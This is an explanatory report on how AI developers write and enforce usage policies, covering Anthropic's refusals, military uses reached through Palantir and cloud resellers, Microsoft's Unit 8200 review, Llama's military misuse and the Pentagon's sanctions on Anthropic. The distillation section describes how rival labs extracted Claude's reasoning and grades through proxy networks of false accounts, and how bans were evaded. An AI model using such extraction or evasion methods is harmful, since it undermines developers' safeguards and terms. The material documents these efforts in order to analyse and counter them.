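Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025) reported in October that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude to conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop. Until then, they had used it only for tasks like analysing cyber threats. Claude would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence and produce military content such as war games and training materials, and customers would get test environments to explore future uses. The report relied on one unnamed source, and Anthropic didn't respond to a request for comment. But by January 2026 the terms for the Department of War permitted offensive cyber operations, so at least that part of the report appears to have been right.

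The source told Axios that better and more reliable models had made these uses safe enough to allow. That is plausible, since Anthropic gave unreliability as a reason for refusing autonomous weapons, and a company that gives that reason should loosen its rules as its models improve. But that same autumn, the department began demanding the removal of all restrictions. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic planned the changes before or after it heard the demand.

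All four companies moved in the direction government buyers wanted, and each change made it easier for those buyers to do without a stricter supplier. No public document shows one company relaxing a rule because another had. The competition Meta and Google mentioned was between countries. Rivalry with China gives a company a reason to think that military use of its models is good, and a company that believes this has no reason to forbid it. That rivalry doesn't make Google more likely to lose the Pentagon as a customer, because the Pentagon was never going to switch to a Chinese developer.

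### Two rules that Anthropic kept

In 2025, Anthropic turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. Two senior officials told Albergotti that the contractors wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic refused to make an exception to its policy. The policy limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use its models. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing the policy selectively for political reasons, and of keeping its terms vague so that it could interpret them broadly.

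The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because the policy didn't define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. Anthropic had rewritten its law enforcement rules that year, explaining that the old exceptions for back-office tools and analysis were sometimes hard to follow. OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* pointed out that this might not rule out legal monitoring. A police contractor could therefore have done things with OpenAI's models that it couldn't do with Claude.

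Anthropic declined to comment, so the account relies on two anonymous officials who were annoyed with the company. They had an obvious reason to make Anthropic look difficult but less reason to invent a refusal, and what they described matches the published policy. It is less clear how much the refusal hurt Anthropic. The company was offering Claude to government agencies for $1, so it can't have lost much in direct fees from them, though contractors presumably paid more. Albergotti describes political damage, saying the refusal deepened hostility to Anthropic inside the administration.

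The second rule meant giving up some sales. Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China and some other places, but companies based there could still get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, that firm can't use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

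Anthropic's stated reason was that Chinese law can force companies, wherever they operate, to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic also worried that these companies would use Claude to serve foreign militaries or to develop competing AI.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, reports that an Anthropic executive acknowledged competitors would probably pick up some of the business and put the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei's February 2026 statement put the loss at several hundred million dollars. Both figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check how much these customers would have spent. Even the lower figure is comparable to the full value of Anthropic's agreement with the Department of War.

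This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up substantial sales to keep a rule. It is weaker evidence that the company will act against its interests more generally, because some of the excluded firms were potential rivals. The ban also matched US policy towards China, so Anthropic could expect approval for it in Washington, whereas refusing the law enforcement contractors brought only trouble there. The smaller refusal is therefore the better test of whether Anthropic will keep a rule under pressure.

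### Rivals who train on a model's answers

Some customers break a developer's terms to compete with it. In distillation, a company trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but Anthropic's terms don't allow rivals to distill Claude.

The rival sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also ask for reasoning and grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from the Chinese company DeepSeek that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Other prompts had Claude grade responses against criteria so that DeepSeek could use the grades in further training.

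Anthropic has published or sent to Congress several counts of this activity. An exchange is a request together with the model's answer.

| Disclosed | Company accused | Period | False accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not stated | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Not stated | Part of about 24,000 | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million |
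| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 3,500 | Over 151 million |

The June figures come from a letter to US senators, reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September figures are in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the totals for Alibaba shouldn't be added.

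Anthropic could see much more here than on Claude Gov. It had the text of the requests, the internet addresses they came from and the payment methods. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts did not look like ordinary data analysis, even though a single one might. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

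Anthropic could also close the accounts, but this didn't accomplish much because new ones replaced them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

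Detection by Anthropic does little to deter distillers, because they can replace a banned account cheaply and keep the answers they have already collected.

Anthropic responded in February with classifiers to detect distillation requests and tools to spot coordinated accounts. It shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which proxy services exploited most. It began working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for honest customers.

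The later counts suggest that these measures didn't stop the practice, but they don't show that the measures failed completely, since better detection would also raise the number of exchanges Anthropic finds. If the 3,500 accounts in the September figures were those active on the busiest day, when Anthropic recorded nearly 3 million exchanges, each account averaged about 850 exchanges. Nobody types that many requests by hand, but a company's software routinely sends that many in a day, so a limit on volume would also block many legitimate businesses.

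Other evidence supports the general accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US models. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports the agencies' claims that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core" of their development strategy.

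The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data, and both the agencies and Anthropic want tighter controls on China's access to American technology. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* notes that Anthropic sent its June letter to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that Anthropic has attributed campaigns against Claude to seven China-based labs, but that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry. The number of exchanges indicates how much a rival copied but doesn't measure how much its model improved as a result.

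Developers have a stronger commercial reason to enforce the ban on distillation than most other rules, because distillers pay for access but use it to build products that may take away the developer's other customers. Anthropic investigated distillers, named them and took the matter to Congress, yet it still reported a very large volume of forbidden use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August, mentions that one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, the most capable it had. A developer has less to gain from the same effort when a forbidden use harms strangers.

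The distillation cases also show the limits of the ownership rule of September 2025. The Decoder expected the rule to affect Alibaba, among other companies, and less than a year later Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet. The rule worked on companies that signed up under their own names, and Anthropic gave up the revenue from those companies. To keep out the others, Anthropic would have to find out who is behind each account, including resellers' accounts. Stricter checks would also put off some honest customers, so a developer that wants to grow quickly has a reason not to make its checks too strict.

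## Forbidden uses through resellers, contractors and released weights

Anthropic could trace distillers who came through proxy services because their requests still reached systems it could monitor. When a cloud company or contractor runs the model, the requests may stay with that company or its customer, and the developer then learns of a forbidden use only if somebody tells it. The following five cases show how uses that a developer's or cloud provider's rules forbade, or seemed to forbid, came to light.

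| Case | Rule | Route | Who brought it to light | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon tests of OpenAI models, 2023 | OpenAI's ban on military use | Microsoft's cloud | Unnamed sources, including OpenAI employees, through the press in 2026 | No known action |
| Raid in Venezuela, January 2026 | Anthropic's terms for the Department of War | Palantir, a defence software company | Unnamed sources, through the press | Alleged no breach |
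| School strike in Minab, Iran, February 2026 | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Palantir's targeting software | The press, though Claude's part in the strike is unknown | Alleged no breach |
| Surveillance of Palestinians, 2025 | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Microsoft's cloud, bought directly | The Guardian, partly from sources outside Microsoft | Disabled some services |
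| Chinese military research, 2024 | Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Downloaded weights | The researchers, in a published paper | Called the use unauthorised |

### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud

In 2023, the Pentagon reportedly tested OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft cloud service, while OpenAI still banned "military and warfare" uses. Gizmodo described the testing in *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, drawing on reporting by Wired. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year under Microsoft's own terms, but didn't say exactly when the Pentagon got access.

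TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* adds that several OpenAI employees revealed the Pentagon's use, and that Azure OpenAI wasn't subject to the same policies. If that is right, the Pentagon may not have broken any promise to OpenAI, because it had made none. Microsoft licensed the technology and sold access on its own terms, so OpenAI's ban didn't reach Microsoft's customers. But anyone who read OpenAI's policy in 2023 would have concluded that armies couldn't use its models.

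It is unclear what OpenAI's managers knew at the time, or why the company declined to answer the question in The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). OpenAI may have already known about Microsoft's government customers, or it may have wanted to avoid committing itself. The reports don't describe what the Pentagon did with the models, and testing them on paperwork would be very different from using them in warfare.

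OpenAI could have insisted that Microsoft impose the ban on its own customers, but that would have meant a dispute with a major investor. The press reported the tests two years after OpenAI dropped the ban.

### The raid in Venezuela

The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February 2026 that US forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation itself, not only in preparing for it, but Axios could not confirm what Claude did (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026).

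In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) writes that Claude appeared, through Palantir's software, on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. He argues that it played no meaningful role, because language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of the applications Palantir builds. These accounts are compatible, because a model that summarises incoming reports during a raid is in use even if nobody relies on it for a decision.

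It's also unclear whether any rule forbade this. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* points out that Anthropic's public policy prohibits using its products to facilitate violence, and the mission included bombing several sites in Caracas. But the department had its own terms, which permitted foreign intelligence analysis. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its policy. Anthropic couldn't read the prompts, so it was presumably confident because of what its partners and the department said, or because the terms were broad.

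Accounts conflict over what Anthropic asked afterwards. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official claims that an Anthropic executive contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the raid had involved Claude, and did so in a way that implied disapproval because there had been shooting. According to Albergotti, the conversation happened at one of the companies' regular check-ins, and the Palantir executive "gathered" from it that Anthropic disapproved. The Palantir executive then reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

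Emil Michael, the under secretary, gave his version on a podcast in March. He said he feared that American forces would be left at risk if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such operation (Ma 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

Anthropic called the account of the exchange false. It denied discussing Claude's use in specific operations with the department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception could cover, for example, a question about whether Claude had worked properly during the raid. Ma writes that Anthropic has described the inquiry as routine, and Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports a denial that the company expressed concern. Both leave more room for a conversation to have taken place than a flat denial would.

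The officials' versions agree, but they may all go back to one Palantir executive's impression of one conversation, so they are weaker evidence than three separate witnesses would be. The story also grew as people repeated it. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites Axios as saying that Anthropic contacted Palantir "to raise concerns", but Axios had only cited an official who described a question and an implication.

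Whatever Anthropic asked, Palantir told the Pentagon about it. To enforce a usage policy through an intermediary, a developer needs the intermediary to report how customers use its model. Palantir had little reason to do that, since the Pentagon is a major customer and, as Albergotti notes, Palantir doesn't try to control how the US government uses its technology. Anthropic's question later became one of the Pentagon's reasons for sanctioning the company, which gives other developers a reason not to ask such questions.

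### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, and Amnesty International counted more than 150, including at least 120 children. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault.

American forces were selecting targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs partly on Claude. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how Maven suggested targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015. A US official told the Post that an intelligence error had probably caused the strike.

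Nobody has established publicly whether Claude contributed to that error. The sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame analysts who missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They think the site was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and they say Claude's job in Maven was to scan and summarise documents. Their account fits a later finding, relayed by The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike but others missed the analyst's note.

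The question isn't fully settled, because officials added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the war, and The Philadelphia Inquirer couldn't establish whether the school was one of them.

Amodei discussed the strike with Bloomberg in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use didn't violate Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision" and he thought the military had followed it.

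The Next Web objects that someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether the principle was obeyed. The objection is right about the second half of Amodei's answer, because Anthropic had to take the military's word that an officer really made the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US operations in the Middle East, had said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Amodei's answer is correct about the rule itself, since Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare doesn't cover a model that suggests a target for an officer to approve.

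The pace of the campaign makes it harder to know what such a decision involved. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams worked at once and had vetted many of the targets in advance. But three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have had an updated review.

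Anthropic's rule restricts who makes the decision to strike but doesn't require the information behind it to be current. An officer who approved the strike on the school on the basis of a decade-old description would have complied, so even perfect monitoring of compliance wouldn't have prevented the strike.

### What Microsoft's review could examine

Israel's Ministry of Defense bought storage and AI services directly from Microsoft, not through a reseller, under standard terms that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft still had trouble seeing what the ministry did with the services, because it had promised customers not to look at their content.

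In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that a first review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. The company acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds.

On 6 August, The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls it had obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Seven weeks after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. He wrote that the evidence supported "elements" of the newspaper's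 reporting. Sources quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200, an elite spy agency, had violated the company's terms.

The reviewers did this by examining Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening any recordings. This material included evidence of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands.

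Storage records might help reveal a forbidden use. Phone-quality audio takes up about half a megabyte a minute, so a hypothetical unit that saved five million two-minute calls a day would add about 5 terabytes daily, or nearly 2 petabytes a year. That much storage would show up on a bill. But a large archive of medical scans or satellite images could take up as much space, so a reviewer who didn't know what to look for might not suspect anything.

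This may be why the second review found what the first had missed. The Guardian had made a precise allegation, and Smith acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get because of its privacy commitments. A developer or cloud provider can apparently confirm a forbidden use from billing records and internal emails if somebody tells it where to look.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out a weakness in this method: nobody examined the contents of the military data, so Microsoft acted on circumstantial evidence. Microsoft partly made up for this by giving the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. This is sensible for a company that can't or won't read a customer's files, but it works only if the company can cut off the service when the customer's answer isn't good enough.

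Lawfare presents the case as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Unlike Anthropic with Claude Gov, Microsoft had such a switch, but it controlled only Microsoft's own service. The Guardian's sources, cited by GeekWire, said that the data transfer took place in early August and that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. If the sources are right, the customer had begun leaving weeks before Microsoft acted, and the surveillance may have continued on another cloud.

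Microsoft closed its investigation in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and describes a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It is also re-examining how it manages security clearances in certain countries. Those clearances may stop employees there from telling head office about a forbidden project. All these measures would help Microsoft learn about breaches from people while it keeps its promise not to read customers' content.

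### How a licence for downloaded weights works

A developer that releases its model's weights has no service to disable or bills to examine, so its rules depend on the licence that comes with the files. Meta's licence for Llama 2 lets users run, copy and modify the model for free if they follow the acceptable use policy. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include a copy of the licence. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the permission, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it, but nothing in the files enforces this. Users can also train away the model's refusals on their own machines.

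Even if copyright covers a trained model, which is uncertain, a forbidden use might not infringe it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a US appeals court ruled that people who played World of Warcraft with forbidden bots had broken their contract but hadn't infringed the game's copyright, because the ban on bots had nothing to do with copying. A court might treat a ban on military use the same way. Meta could then sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show how much money it had lost when somebody misused a free model. Copyright law, by contrast, can provide fixed damages without proof of loss.

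### Llama and the Chinese military

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama 2 model. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had described it in a paper that June. They trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on military material so that it could gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's policy plainly forbade this. There was no public evidence that Chinese forces had put ChatBIT into service.

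Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and against its policy. It also argued that a single outdated American model hardly mattered, given how much China was investing in AI. Days later, it made an exception to that policy for US national security agencies. Meta doesn't appear to have sued the researchers, and there is no widely reported case of any developer suing over a forbidden use of released weights.

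A lawsuit would have achieved almost nothing. Meta would have needed a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese military institute, and even if it had won, the copies would have remained. The researchers named the model in a published paper, so they don't seem to have worried about the licence. A team that kept its work secret would probably have escaped notice.

### Whether a licence does anything without visibility

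The best argument for these licences is that many users are companies with assets, lawyers and a reputation to protect, and Klyman expected such companies to comply. Large companies are also more likely to be caught, since more people know what they are doing. Defenders can make this argument without claiming that the licences stop armies.

Suppose each person on a forbidden project has a 0.5% chance per year of exposing it, independently of the others. A team of five has about a 2.5% chance of exposure in a year, while a company with 200 people on the project has a 63% chance. The Llama 2 licence can therefore deter a large company even though the developer can't see anyone's machines. The licence also required companies to ask Meta for separate permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. This term, too, relies on the difficulty of hiding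 use by a large company.

This deterrent is weaker when a company can switch to a model with no such rules. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict how the model is used. A defence contractor whose lawyers object to Llama's terms can build the same product on a model like R1. Meta's licence would then only have kept Llama out of the product.

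Defenders also argue that a published ban sets a norm that others can apply. A site that hosts models can remove a modified version that breaks the licence, and a university can refuse to approve a project, without asking the developer. The ban also let Meta describe the Chinese project as a breach, rather than only say that it disliked the result. Still, outsiders can apply the norm only to work they can see, which is mostly work that its makers chose to publish.

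The argument about liability depends least on monitoring. Suppose a start-up uses Llama to give medical advice without a medical licence, which Meta's policy prohibits, and a harmed patient sues both companies. The lawsuit reveals the use, so Meta did not need to monitor the start-up. Meta can cite the ban as evidence that the start-up misused the model, and ask the start-up to cover its costs. The patient may gain nothing from this, and Meta may not recover its costs if the start-up is bankrupt.

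## What a government can do to a supplier that refuses

A company that dislikes a developer's usage policy can bargain, refuse to sign, or buy from a rival, but it can't make the developer sell to it or stop others from buying. If its laws allow, a government can also order the developer to supply it, exclude the developer from public contracts, and press other firms to stop dealing with the developer.

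American courts treat the government differently as a customer than as a sovereign. When it awards or ends a contract, courts give it some of the freedom of a private employer, even if the contractor complains of being punished for speaking out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that this more lenient test doesn't apply when the government uses its sovereign power. Nobody disputed that the Department of War could replace Anthropic with another supplier; the lawsuits concerned the department's other actions.

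### From a negotiation to a deadline

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed using Claude more widely by adding it to GenAI.mil, which gives military staff access to commercial AI models. The department insisted that Anthropic drop all usage restrictions as a condition, but Anthropic kept its two bans.

From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. In an email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company wasn't second-guessing how the military ran its operations. The emails stayed respectful, but the dispute was becoming public. Amodei published an essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and gave an interview to The New York Times on 12 February. A week later, a senior Pentagon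 official said the department was "dead serious" about cutting off Anthropic and making its own vendors do the same, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He also mentioned that he could instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and didn't say that its models were unsafe.

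Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation a little over an hour later. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after the announcement.

### What each measure did

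The government threatened or took six measures, which reached very different groups of people.

| Measure | What it did | Whom it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, 24 February | Would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its two bans | Anthropic |
| President's order, 27 February | Told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, some of them within six months | Every federal agency |
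| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Forbade "any commercial activity with Anthropic" | Every company doing business with the military, even in its civilian work |
| Designation under section 3252, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | The department, and contractors supplying those systems |
| Designation under section 4713 | Excluded Claude from the department's information systems | The department, and contractors working for it |
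| Removal memorandum, 5 March | Set a deadline of 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | All parts of the department, and contractors in their defence work |

The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day the President gave his order, and an official at the State Department told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stopped staff from using Claude, though neither had any part in the argument over weapons and surveillance. A large company could also tell all its divisions to drop a supplier, but it couldn't threaten the supplier, as Trump did, with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the changeover.

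The two designations rest on different statutes. Congress passed what became section 3252 after concerns in 2010 that the globalization of the technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, from a 2018 act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to use against an American company. Both require the official in charge to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

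Section 3252 requires the department to notify Congress but doesn't provide the usual hearing for the supplier. Under section 4713, the supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion. An agency head can postpone both for urgent national security reasons, and Hegseth did. The D.C. Circuit explained that a supplier can challenge a section 4713 exclusion only in that court and within 60 days. Anthropic therefore had to fight two cases at once. It won against the first designation in August and lost against the second in September. Because the two overlap, the victory didn't get Claude back into the department's systems.

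### Pressure on other companies

Hegseth's announcement went furthest beyond what an ordinary customer could do. Amazon Web Services, for example, works for the military and also sells Claude. Read literally, the announcement required the company either to stop selling Claude to all customers, including hospitals and banks, or to give up its military business.

Section 3252 doesn't authorise that. The same day, Anthropic told contractors in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that a designation could affect only their use of Claude on the department's contracts. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower than the announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

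Many customers were worried anyway, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze.

A contractor may find it sensible to drop Claude even where the law doesn't require it. Suppose Claude saves a company $1 million a year in its civilian work, and the company earns $50 million a year from defence contracts. If keeping Claude creates a 3% chance of losing those contracts, the expected loss is $1.5 million, which is more than Claude saves. The department can create a risk of that size just by being unclear about what it forbids.

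Complying with the narrower rule is also hard. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find all use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude. A company that bans Claude everywhere at least avoids having to separate its military uses from its civilian ones. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

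### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) put the company's annual revenue at $14 billion. The two-year, $200 million contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.7% of that revenue.

The other measures put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic estimated it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. Its overall estimate was "multiple billions of dollars", which its finance chief, Krishna Rao, had adjusted for how likely each customer was to take "a maximal reading" of the measures, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. If "multiple billions" means at least two, the possible loss was at least 20 times the most the agreement could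 have brought in each year.

Nobody has measured what Anthropic lost. The estimate assumed that all the measures would stay in place, but the California court temporarily blocked most of them on 26 March, less than four weeks after Hegseth's announcement. The government later argued that the company had suffered no real stigma, citing reports that its revenue grew in the spring. The court gave this little weight because its own order was protecting Anthropic by then. Still, the growth shows that the remaining partial exclusion wasn't ruinous.

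Anthropic kept its two bans despite the threat. A smaller company that sells mostly to defence contractors might not survive the same treatment, and it would know this before it began to negotiate.

### How long the department needed Claude

In February 2026, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, where people used it through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Three rival models were available on unclassified systems. A senior administration official told Axios that they "are just behind" in specialised government work, which made an abrupt switch difficult.

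Rivals quickly agreed to replace Claude. xAI accepted "all lawful uses" for classified systems on 23 February, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. Hegseth met Amodei the next day, so the department already had a substitute under contract when it issued its ultimatum. OpenAI followed on 27 February. Michael later listed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on classified networks, though several of these companies mainly sell chips or cloud services.

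Replacing Claude took much longer than signing the contracts. Engineers had to install other models in government-controlled environments. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining staff who relied on Claude would take even longer. In MeriTalk's *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit*, Michael admitted that relying on a single provider had been a challenge but thought the department's work with other suppliers would make the switch easier.

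The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days in the memorandum of 5 March, which moved the deadline to early September. Her memorandum of 2 April restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

The two memorandums are almost identical, but Breaking Defense found that the April one no longer calls Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. A week earlier, the California court had blocked the designation but left the department free to switch suppliers by other lawful means. Davies may have changed the wording so that the removal could go ahead as an ordinary purchasing decision.

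By 10 September, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, including everything on Palantir's Maven system, which it had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's claim that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael had pushed for the change, so he had a reason to present it favorably. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to features the government systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents, and didn't compare the models themselves.

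On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of that report, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to Claude's presence in many systems. The delay was less than six weeks when measured from Hegseth's original date.

The delays are only moderate evidence that the department depended on Claude, because some of them were bureaucratic. For example, the Air Force took seven weeks after the April memorandum to issue its own order, which is less than a page long. The original six-month period is better evidence, because Hegseth set it on the day he called Anthropic a security risk, one day before the war with Iran began.

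The continued talks support the same conclusion. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" and that time was running out. The court found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company. Michael may have wanted to keep the product, or he may have hoped that the punishment would make Anthropic concede what it had refused in negotiations.

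In April, Anthropic announced that it would offer its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. News reports cited by the court said that NASA and the department's own National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. Michael insisted that Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor" to the department, but MeriTalk describes the administration as trying to keep the company's cyber models separate from the dispute. The government could use other models to summarise documents, but apparently still wanted the one best at finding software weaknesses.

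Anthropic therefore had some bargaining power for roughly six months, while the department moved its work to other models, but it didn't try to use that power. Amodei offered to keep supplying Anthropic's models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, until the move was complete. Withdrawing support during a war would have seemed to confirm the department's fears about the company.

### Whether the law can force a developer to drop a limit

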